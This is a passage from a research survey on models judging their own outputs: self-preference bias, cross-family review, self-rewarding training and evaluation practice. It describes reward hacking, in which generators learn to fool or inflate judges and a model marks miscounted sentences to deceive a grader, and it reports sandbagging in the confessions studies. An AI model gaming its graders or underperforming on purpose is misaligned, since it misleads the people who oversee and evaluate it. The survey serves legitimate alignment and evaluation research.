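Some of these repairs had little to do with finding mistakes in reasoning. In one of GPT-5.5's drafts, Claude only removed formatting marks that had kept the test program from reading the code. Xiang and colleagues don't report how many repairs were of this kind. They also note that a reviewer that has to write out a whole program may be more likely to rewrite a good one, so GPT-5.5 might have done less harm if the prompt had first told it to check whether any change was necessary.

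A much larger comparison favours cross-model review. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including maths, logic puzzles and questions of fact. For each pair of generator and judge, they measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers the judge accepted, which is the simplest form of the generation-verification gap. In the main comparison of 21 models trained for chat or reasoning, gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers, larger when it judged answers from others in its family, and largest when it judged answers from other families. The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers.

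One reason may be that these models had already checked their answers while writing them. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek family, but in only 1–2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. Lu and colleagues also found that judges accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions resembled the judges' own.

The averages also mix the effect of independence with the effect of ability. A strong model that judges other families mostly judges weaker models, whose answers contain more errors to remove. The judge in the earlier example, which accepted 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, added 19 points when the generator was right half the time. The same judge would add only 5 points if the generator were right 90% of the time. A strong model could therefore gain little from judging itself even if it has no bias towards its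 own answers.

Weaker models also make mistakes that are easier to spot. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own and one another's solutions to hard maths problems, and all three most easily caught errors in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions. GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini may have missed its errors because they were hard to spot rather than because it was lenient towards itself.

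The experiment on medical images by Jin and colleagues deals with this problem better than most. They found that each model was more likely to accept its own errors, even after accounting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each generator's errors were. So for these small models, sharing the generator's weights made the judge worse, beyond any difference in ability. When the models used their own verdicts as feedback, at most 6% of the initially wrong answers in any of the five datasets had become correct after five rounds.

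Public records of code review can't settle the question for current products. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb point out that these records name the reviewing product but rarely the model behind it, and that nobody knows which defects the code contained. They propose inserting known defects into realistic code changes, then having the same model, a related model and an unrelated one review them.

### Separate agents built on one model

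Developers often use the same model for the reviewer and the generator but separate them in every other respect. For example, the application-building system in Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post has a planner that turns a short request into a specification, a generator that writes the software, and an evaluator that tests it. The first version ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

The evaluator is a separate agent with its own instructions, and it exchanges files with the generator instead of sharing a conversation. It can also use a browser tool to click through the running application as a user would. It grades the result of each stage on several criteria, and the stage fails if any grade falls below a fixed threshold.

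The generator and evaluator still share a model, and they also share some standards because they agree before each stage on what will count as finished. One agreement contained 27 criteria. Agreeing in advance makes the evaluator's objections specific, but the later tests may not cover a requirement that both agents overlooked.

Anthropic compared the full system with a single agent on a request to build a video game maker. In the single agent's version, the game did not respond to the player's input. The full system produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. The comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution, because the planner had also expanded the request into a 16-feature specification.

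The evaluator's reports give better evidence of its value. In a later version for music production, built with Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator found that the recording button did not record and that users could not move clips along the timeline. Faults like these appear when someone uses the program, so the browser tool may have mattered more than the separate session. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.6 could handle many tasks well without an evaluator, and that the evaluator was worth its cost only for work the generator could not yet do reliably alone.

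*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) also found that separating the reviewer did not help by itself. It compared several arrangements of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents on 105 programming problems. The model passed 77% of the problems whether it had no review, criticised its own program, or had a separate call review it. With two independent reviewers, it passed 75%.

The pass rate rose to 87%, or about ten more programs, when a third agent criticised the review before the first agent changed any code. Qiu and Gill attribute the gain to structured disagreement, but some of it may come from extra computation, because this arrangement also allows many more rounds of review.

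The same arrangement did worse than a single reviewer, with an F1 of 0.457 against 0.495, when Qiu and Gill compared its comments with those of human reviewers on 100 code changes. In one case the critic raised a real problem, the reviewer dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic conceded. Qiu and Gill then required the agents to support their disagreements with evidence from the code, and F1 rose to 0.533. They wrote the rule after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller on other benchmarks.

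### How much current reviewers miss

Even a recent model working in a clean session with tools is far from a reliable reviewer. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 patches to review, written by various coding agents. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests, but they did not see the writing agent's messages, the official fix or the tests that decided the score.

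Claude Opus 5.5, the largest of the three, accepted 67% of the wrong patches at its low effort setting and 45% at high effort. Effort controls how much a model thinks and uses its tools. Raising it changed the reviewer's results substantially without a new session or a new model, so comparisons between models should account for effort. Across all three models and three effort settings, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones, so the stricter reviews did not come from rejecting everything.

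The standard may have been too strict, because 32 of the 55 wrong patches failed a test for behaviour that the original problem report may not have required. When those patches are excluded, the study no longer supports its claim that high effort is more accurate.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) report a bleaker result in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. When models had to accept or reject finished code without knowing who had written it, they were right only 53% of the time, little better than guessing. Cuadron and Gupta also gave coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the one before. On average, the agents completed 51% of the chains. This rose to 59% when agents whose code failed hidden tests were told only that verification had failed and given one attempt at repair. The agents could fix some of their mistakes once they knew that something was wrong, but they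 rarely found this out by reviewing the code.

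## Training one model to do both jobs

A persona, a label or a fresh session changes only what the model reads when it judges. Training changes the weights, so it could make a model better at finding its own mistakes, not just more likely to object. It can also save money, because a model that grades itself needs no separate judge during training. But the grades change the same weights that produced them, so if the model wrongly favors some kind of response, training can make it write more responses of that kind.

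### The loop, step by step

Yuan and colleagues started from human data. They trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with good answers and on 1,630 examples of judging, each with a short justification and a score out of 5. An earlier version of the model had written the justifications and scores, but the team kept only those whose order matched human rankings of the same answers. The loop then ran as follows:

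1. A fixed helper model writes new instructions.
2. The model being trained writes four answers to each instruction.
3. The same model scores every answer three times, and a program averages the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a pair. If the scores are equal, the program drops the pair.
5. An update makes the model more likely to write the winning answer and less likely to write the losing one. The method is called *direct preference optimization*, or DPO.
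6. The updated model does both jobs in the next round.

The table shows how the model changed. GPT-4 decided the wins against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | Agreement with human rankings | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Answer length (first model = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human data only | 78.7% | 9.9% | 1.0 |
| After one round of self-reward | 80.4% | 15.4% | 1.4 |
| After two rounds | 81.7% | 20.4% | 2.3 |

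Without the human-ranked judging examples, the model agreed with the human rankings only 65.1% of the time. Those examples added 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-reward added another 3. The test used only 541 ranked answers, so the 3 points could be due to chance, but those rounds did not visibly make the judge worse.

The rise in wins is also hard to interpret, because the answers more than doubled in length and judges tend to rate long answers highly. When the researchers themselves compared answers to 50 instructions, without knowing which model had written them, they also found larger advantages for the later versions. The model gained little on maths and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the loop mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, as we would expect if the judge shares the generator's errors.

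### How an error in judging feeds itself

Suppose the judge gives an undeserved half point to any answer that opens by praising the question. Suppose also that the model opens a quarter of its answers this way, and that its answers are otherwise equally good. If it writes four answers to an instruction, some will open with praise and some won't about 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴ − 0.25⁴). Each time, an answer with praise wins, and the update makes praise more common. Random scoring errors would mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but this error always pushes in the same direction.

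*Reward hacking* occurs when training or revision raises a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Yuan and colleagues left open whether it could happen in their loop. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found it in a simpler setting, where one model both edited and graded essays and its weights never changed.

The experiment used 23 college application essays written by people. One copy of the model graded each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, another copy rewrote it, and the two repeated this five times. GPT-3.5 did both jobs in one set of runs, and GPT-4 did both in another. Three human annotators then scored each version using the same grading guide, without seeing the other versions.

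GPT-3.5's grades for its own essays rose well above the human scores. By the last round the human scores were falling, while the model's grades stayed high. Both sets of scores rose steadily only for grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after the first revision or fell in later ones. GPT-4 also graded its own essays too generously, but the human scores for its essays rose towards the end.

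Pan and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 grade each version again without the earlier conversation. Those grades stayed close to the human scores, although the weights were the same. The researchers also let the writer and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's grades clearly departed from the human ones, more so with three rounds than with one. The gap was no longer significant when one saw more rounds than the other.

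The amount of context alone cannot explain this, because the unequal settings contained more text than the setting where both copies saw one round. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared context leads both copies to misread the grading guide in the same way. With 23 essays in each setting, though, a gap may exist even where the difference was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues did not try a different model as judge, so the experiment is better evidence about shared context than about shared weights.

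### When training rewards leniency

If the weights do change, the model has another way to raise its score. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied this at the company Cohere. They turned each instruction into a checklist of K requirements and had a model answer yes or no to each:

reward = (number of requirements the judge marks as met) / K

For example, an instruction might ask for three bullet points, a mention of Paris, and no use of the word "travel". A response that meets two of these requirements gets a reward of 2/3. Training used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several responses and each update makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

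With a separate, fixed judge, the model can raise its reward only by writing responses that the judge rates higher. If the model judges its own responses, training can also raise the reward by making it say yes more often. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse", and it happened in their run without safeguards. The model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following that a program can grade, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps, while the reward it gave itself rose. Once the judge approves everything, all responses earn the same reward, so the generator can no longer learn from it which responses are better.

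To fix this, they mix correctly labelled judging examples into the training and penalise the model for approving items indiscriminately. They conclude that a model needs some protection of this kind to train usefully on its own verdicts.

The generator can also get better at convincing a judge that wrong answers are right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about school maths answers and withheld the answer key from both the generator and the judge. The generator had to answer without reasoning, which held its accuracy at about 20%. Training raised the judge's approval rate from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. In a control run that used the answer key as the reward, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's overestimate of accuracy barely changed.

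The overestimate equals the wrong answers the judge accepts minus the right answers it rejects, both as shares of all answers, so it can't exceed the generator's error rate. If the generator is right 95% of the time, the overestimate can be at most 5 points. If it is right 20% of the time, the limit is 80 points. Zhou's headline figure of 73.5 points comes from a generator in this low range that was deliberately handicapped. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its accuracy was 84% and the overestimate was about 9 points.

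Other judges did not catch the new mistakes reliably either. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen, Llama and Gemma, all three agreeing | 43.8 | 55.2 |

The errors had become more convincing to models in general, not just to the one that made them. Llama-3.1-8B still did much better than Qwen3-4B, so changing the judge helped somewhat.

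Changing the order of the judge's steps helped far more. The judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when the prompt told it to recompute the answer and then give a verdict, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before comparing. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its rate of false acceptance cannot exceed its own error rate, here about 7%. Using these verdicts as the training reward prevented the hacking.

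The model could solve about 93% of these problems when it acted as judge, so it was capable of avoiding most of the mistakes it made as generator. The remedy would do little to correct errors that the generator and judge share.

### A critic tied to checkable tasks

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 partly on the model's judgments of its own responses. For maths, code and other tasks with checkable results, programs and tests supplied much of the reward. For writing and open-ended questions, the model compared its responses in pairs, using written criteria such as clarity and relevance.

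This critic learned from two outside signals. Before reinforcement learning began, the model was trained to judge responses using preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, the critic was continually updated using the objective results of the model's attempts at checkable tasks. These updates address the risk that a judge trained only once becomes outdated as the generator's responses change.

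The method assumes that judging skill carries over from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. A critic that learns to reject failing programs should become more careful in general, but a program's tests contain no information about whether an essay is moving. In July 2025, users' blind votes on Chatbot Arena placed Kimi K2 fifth among all models. This is good outside evidence about the quality of its responses but weak evidence about the critic, because the ranking also reflects the rest of its training.

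### A verifier that experts and a second verifier check

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) worked on mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. When they asked a generator to write a proof and then assess it, the generator tended to call the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Their training had to make the generator as critical of its own proofs as the verifier was.

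Mathematicians provided the outside signal by scoring a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The closer the verifier's score was to theirs, the higher its reward. But a verifier could still be rewarded for giving a bad proof the right score with invented reasons. The mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's written analyses, and the team used these grades to train a *meta-verifier*, which checks whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score.

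When the verifier's reward included the meta-verifier's grade, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier also measured that quality, so some of the gain may come from training the verifier to get higher grades from the meta-verifier, not from better analyses.

The generator then had to write a proof followed by an assessment of it. If both followed the required format, its reward was

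reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-score − proof score|) × quality of the assessment

The verifier supplies the proof score and the meta-verifier the quality score, both between 0 and 1. A generator that calls a fatally flawed proof correct gets a reward of 0. If it reports the flaws and explains them well, it gets 0.24, and a correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. Unlike a critic persona, this reward does not favour harshness, because marking down a correct proof also lowers the generator's reward.

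The verifier and the generator were separate copies during this stage, so the generator could not raise its reward by making the verifier more lenient, as happened at Cohere. Each new generator still started from the verifier's weights. Later rounds combined both skills in one model.

As the proofs became harder to grade, the team had the verifier analyse each proof many times and the meta-verifier check the flaws that the verifier reported. In the last two rounds, the labels produced this way replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that spot checks agreed well with expert judgement. By then, the labels were based on expert judgement only indirectly, through earlier expert grades, and this basis was sound only as long as those grades still applied to the new proofs.

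In the final test, one model both wrote and judged the proofs. For each problem it wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the most promising for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then graded the proof it had scored highest. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. On problems it did not fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs.

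This is strong evidence that training can make self-assessment useful, because outside graders evaluated the proofs the model had picked using its own verdicts. It does not show that sharing weights helped, since an equally well-trained separate verifier might have picked the same proofs.

### Confessions

The next approach trains the model to report honestly on its answer without trying to change the answer itself. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a "confession" that lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

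A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a test can keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That seems to be a percentage of all cases, not just of violations. If a model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, 4.4% would mean that it concealed or missed 22% of its violations.

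The reward model has no answer key, so a model could in principle hack its judgement too. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honest confessions to earn more reward anyway. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a trick, so the trick earns more reward on average. If a false denial would also fool the confession's judge half the time, an honest confession with evidence of the trick earns more reward than the denial as long as it convinces that judge more than half the time.

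OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was poor at counting words. The task was to write sentences with a set number of words. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words, and the judge became worse at detecting failures. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. The judge could check a miscounted sentence that the model pointed out, though it could hardly find one by itself.

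Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say so clearly. When it had not, training changed little, because even the untrained model rarely accused itself falsely. Training therefore made the model better at telling the two cases apart, not just stricter. The exception was a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly, where the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but left out that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

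A confession is barely separate from the answer, because the same weights produce both in the same conversation and the model can draw on everything it computed while writing the answer. Barak and colleagues think this may be an advantage, since an outside reviewer lacks that access, but they had not yet measured how much it helps.

The method works best when the model has information showing that it did something wrong. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not detected.

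### Models that reward themselves in 2026

Large general models have since adopted self-rewarding. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the same network writes and scores responses to tasks that are hard to verify, and reinforcement learning trains both skills together. Written criteria and a small set of human annotations guide the scoring. DeepSeek describes the scores as highly robust, but they rest on less human supervision than its proof verifier, which relied on expert grades.

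Other systems use the model's own verdicts for fewer decisions. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a coding agent that compares its attempts only after they have passed all the tests. Its verdicts reward good working habits and cannot make a failing program count as a success. Their agreement with an outside model, Kimi K2.5, had an F1 score of around 0.6 to 0.7 and slipped later in training. Guessing between two options would score about 0.5. The agent kept improving anyway, perhaps because the tests limited the harm a bad verdict could do.

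*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) trains one model to write, criticise and revise web pages. It rewards criticism separately and compares each critique only with other critiques of the same draft, so a good draft doesn't raise a critique's reward.

Evidence also suggests that the two skills support each other. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model rewarded only for checking its answers became about as good at producing them as one given ordinary training. *V1* (2026) reports that a model trained both to solve problems and to compare its solutions in pairs reasoned better than one trained only to solve them.

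*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, training one model to argue both sides of a debate while a separate, weaker model picks the winner. The judge's weights stay fixed, so training cannot make it more lenient, but the debaters can still learn to mislead it.

### How good the outside signal has to be

The results so far mostly suggest that one model can judge its own work credibly if its judging is trained and tested against something it did not produce. Cohere's unprotected model collapsed, while the proof verifier, which learned from expert grades, remained useful. Zhou's experiment is a partial exception, because the judge did not need an outside answer once it had committed to its own. But Zhou still needed the hidden answer key to find out that the first method had failed and the second had worked.

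An outside signal can also be too small. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge's prompt until its verdicts matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 software directories. With the same prompt, the verdicts matched only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. In early runs, the agents under test could also open files from previous evaluations and read the answers, so the answer key was no longer an outside check.

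Even an accurate judge may be a poor source of rewards. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test, but the verdict-only judges often did better when used to train a generator. We therefore can't infer from a figure like the 81.7% agreement in Yuan and colleagues' loop how well a judge will work as the generator adapts to it. Among verdict-only judges, those larger than a 4B generator also produced better results than those of the same size. A model that judges itself loses this benefit because its judge and generator are the same size.

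### Where there is nothing to check against

*S3Gym* (2026) had agents score their own moves in games and compared these scores with the games' actual rewards. The scores were only partly reliable, and were less reliable when the reward depended on hidden rules or an opponent's strategy than when a move's effect was immediately visible. This gives a rough idea of how self-scoring changes as feedback becomes less direct. Researchers could measure the scores' reliability only because the games supplied the true reward.

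Many requests have no such reward. People disagree about which of two poems is better, and it may take years to find out whether advice about leaving a job was right. A developer can train the judge on human preferences, but raters choose the advice they like when they read it, before anyone knows how it will turn out.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how hard progress is to measure here, even with a separate judge. Generators trained with judges that did not reason showed severe reward hacking. Generators trained with reasoning judges also scored well with a larger "gold-standard" judge, gpt-oss-120b, with scores that rose slowly at first and then rapidly. Because the larger judge is also a language model, the rise could mean that the answers improved or that the generators had found something both judges score highly, as happened across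 model families in Zhou's experiment.

Theoretical guarantees do not fill this gap. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a loop in which the reward for a response is the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. Among responses of equal length, this reward is highest for the one with the lowest perplexity, so it favours text that is familiar to the model. The reward can make a model more consistent, but it does not measure whether a response is true or good.

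Written criteria can give a judge something definite to apply, but they may reward the wrong thing. The rules for Kimi K2's critic penalise phrases such as "this may not be accurate". This discourages empty disclaimers, but when the evidence is uncertain, even a critic that applies the rules perfectly will favour a confident answer over one with a justified caveat.

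## Why separate judges are recommended and where they fall short

Most developers cannot retrain the model they use, but they can choose a different model to judge its responses, which is the usual advice. AWS's evaluation service requires two models for this reason. By default, the software package described in evalthat's *model grading* stops a model from grading its own responses. Arize, which sells evaluation tools, has the strictest rule. Its *evaluator best practices* tells developers never to use the application's own model as its judge, and to choose another provider's model when possible.

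Arize bases its rule on the finding by Wataoka and colleagues that judges favour text they can easily predict. But some judges in that study did not show the effect, and many newer models do not favour their own answers.

Anthropic's advice has changed. An older guide, *Empirical performance evaluations*, called Claude "highly capable of grading itself". The current one, *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, recommends in a code comment that developers generally judge with a different model, but the sample code below the comment uses Claude Opus 5.5 to both generate and judge responses. An earlier Japanese edition, *強力な実証的評価を作成する*, used Claude Opus 4 to write and Claude Sonnet 4 to judge, which are different models from the same family. Pairs from the same family are also easy to form on AWS, where well over half of the listed judges are versions of Claude.

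Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST, the US standards institute, invited comments until March 2026 on a first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, has since published best practices for automated evaluations and notes that a language model often does the grading. OpenAI is retiring its graders, which could use a model to score responses, along with the evaluation and fine-tuning workflows they supported.

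### What the dissent is about

By contrast, Hamel Husain, who writes guides to AI evaluation for developers, says in *Can I use the same model for both the main task and evaluation?* (hamel.dev, 2025) that using the same model is usually fine, because judging a response is a different task from producing it. He is discussing judges that answer narrow yes/no questions, such as whether a support reply promised a refund that the policy forbids.

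Husain accepts that models can be biased towards their own output, but holds that what matters is how well the judge agrees with people. On narrow questions, developers can usually reach good agreement by revising the prompt against human labels. They should then measure the true positive and true negative rates on labelled examples they have set aside. If "positive" means an acceptable response, the true negative rate is the judge's recall on unacceptable responses, and the false-rejection rate is one minus the true positive rate. Husain suggests another model only if agreement stays poor, since adding a provider can take some organisations a lot of work.

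The two sides agree on more than their rules suggest. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also tells developers to calibrate model judges closely against human experts, and to use programs instead of models wherever a program can do the grading. Both sides would tell a developer with several hundred labelled responses to use the judge that agrees best with the labels. They disagree about what to do before anyone has measured that agreement. A developer with no labels cannot follow Husain's method and has to rely on a rule such as Arize's instead.

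They also have different uses in mind. Husain's developer is checking one product, where self-preference leads the judge to accept bad responses. The labelled sample counts these errors whatever their cause. Someone ranking several models needs labelled responses from each, because the judge may be more lenient with some models than others. Suppose two generators are each right 80% of the time, and one of them is also the judge. It accepts 95% of correct responses from either generator, but 60% of its own wrong responses and only 30% of its rival's. Its own pass rate is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88%, and its rival's is 82%. Labels for only one of the generators would not reveal that the six-point difference is false.

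### Yes/no checks

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested the kind of narrow question that Husain recommends. Twelve models wrote responses and then judged them against *rubrics*, here meaning single yes/no requirements. Programs supplied the right verdicts for two sets of tasks. On IFEval, the requirements were instructions such as "no commas". On LiveCodeBench, the judge had to decide whether a piece of code would pass a particular test.

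For each judge, they calculated

ratio = (share of its own failures that it passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with both. Some of the results:

| Judge | Verdicts on code that are right | Ratio on code | Ratio on simple instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 1.3 |
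| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65% | 0.8 | 1.3 |

On simple instructions, most ratios were close to 1, and Pombal and colleagues found only two that were significantly higher. That supports Husain in cases where the judge can answer by reading the response. The question about code is just as narrow, but to answer it the judge has to work out what the program does. On that question, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of other models, even though 97% of its verdicts were right.

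The ratio does not show how often GPT-5 passed its own failed programs. It would be 20 if GPT-5 passed 40% of its own failures and 2% of other models', and also if it passed 10% and 0.5%. The ratio also does not show that GPT-5 favoured its own text, since GPT-5 may have misread a problem both when writing the program and when judging it.

Pombal and colleagues checked whether strong models' failures are harder to spot. They grouped the responses by how accurately all 12 judges had assessed them, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. This grouping controls for failures that are hard for judges in general, but not for failures that GPT-5 in particular would misjudge. An outside judge could help with either problem if it does not make the same mistake.

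On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with partly subjective requirements, the majority vote of five judges from different model families served as the reference. After correction for general strictness, GPT-5 scored its own responses 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points too high. Self-preference was stronger on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy. It was also stronger on negative requirements, which subtract points from a response that meets them.

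### Judges related to the generator

A judge with a different name can still be a close relative. Developers often train a small model on a larger model's answers and then have the larger model judge the result. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, found that the larger model tends to favour such a "student". They distinguish three relations between the judge and the model that wrote the student's training data:

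- *Same model*: GPT-4o writes the training answers and later judges the student.
- *Inheritance*: one of the two models was fine-tuned from the other, or learned from its output.
- *Same family*: GPT-4o writes the training answers and GPT-4 Turbo judges.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers, then had the teachers judge the students against each other in pairs. For each student, they calculated

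leakage = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

and averaged this over the two students. If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other does, the average is 50% and the leakage score is 10/50, or 20%.

The table shows how the score changed with the relation. All figures are for Mistral students, with GPT-4o and Gemini as the original teachers.

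| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inheritance tests, the first students wrote the training answers for a new generation of students, and the original teachers judged the new students. The preference was almost as strong after the extra generation. The low score for different series is harder to interpret because the judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are older and weaker. A judge whose choices are closer to random gives win rates nearer 50%, which lowers the score even if the judge has the same bias.

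GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no leakage relative to each other, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7%. Both could still be unfair, because the score only compares two judges. If both favor the same style, the score is near zero even when people dislike that style.

The judges could hardly tell which responses came from their own students, with accuracy between 30% and 53% on yes/no questions. A small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote a response was right 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the responses to remove their style lowered the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. So inherited style explains the preference better than recognition does.

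Li and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with human labels. GPT-4 wrongly chose its students' worse responses 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected their better ones. Changing the prompt didn't reduce this gap, which was then 18.3 points, but adjusting the scores using held-out examples cut it to 7.3.

Models may also be related through shared components. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 images, then score their own and one another's captions. All 12 favoured their own, and models within some families favoured each other, which the researchers suspect is due to reused components and overlapping training data. A developer's name is a poor guide to such links. Molmo-7B-D, for instance, is built on a Qwen model. Companies rarely publish their training data, so outside developers often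 cannot find out how closely two models are related.

### When a model also writes the test

Even an unrelated judge cannot correct for a test that suits one of the models. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 passages in each of four languages (Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo). All three models translated the passages into English, and the model that wrote the passages graded the translations. Averaged over the four languages, every model ranked itself first.

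Xu and colleagues then graded with an unrelated translation metric, so that any remaining advantage came from writing the test. The table shows how many places, out of three, each model gained on average compared with its ranking by the other two models.

| Model | Writes the test | Writes the test and grades it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

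An outside grader would have removed most of Claude's advantage but little of GPT-4.1's.

Repetitive writing was one cause of the bias. Heavy repetition spoiled 22.3% of Gemini's passages in the two languages Xu and colleagues examined most closely, and models translated their own garbled text better than other models did. Models also wrote easier passages when they had to translate them at the same time. Choosing more varied passages reduced the bias but did not remove it.

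These languages are an extreme case. Xu and colleagues chose them because all three models translate major languages so well that differences are hard to measure. The reference also consisted only of the other two models' judgments. But Xu and colleagues found self-bias in open-ended chat tasks too, and *Silencer* (2025) describes a similar bias in seven models that wrote their own benchmarks.

### A new judge has its own strictness

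Suppose a developer changes the judge and the generator's pass rate falls from 85% to 78%. The old judge may have favoured the generator, or the new one may be stricter with every model.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found large differences of this kind between judges that were about equally accurate. They tested 60 set-ups, combining ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort. On 124 of the 600 answers, at least 90% of the set-ups, but not all, agreed. The errors on these answers by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra and gpt-oss-120b all came from wrongly rejecting an answer, while those by Gemini 3.7 Flash all came from wrongly approving one.

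The contrast between 0% and 100% is based on few errors. At most six of the 60 set-ups can have dissented on any one of these answers, so the average set-up made no more than about 12 errors on them. But Gemini 3.7 Flash was just as lenient elsewhere. In every part of the test, at least 96.6% of its errors were approvals.

The most lenient judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, is from the same model family as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote all the answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff mention self-preference only as a possibility, and their data cannot confirm it because they include no answers from other models. If Gemini 3.7 Flash approved wrong answers from GPT-5.5 just as readily, its leniency would not be due to the shared family.

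### The cost of a weaker judge

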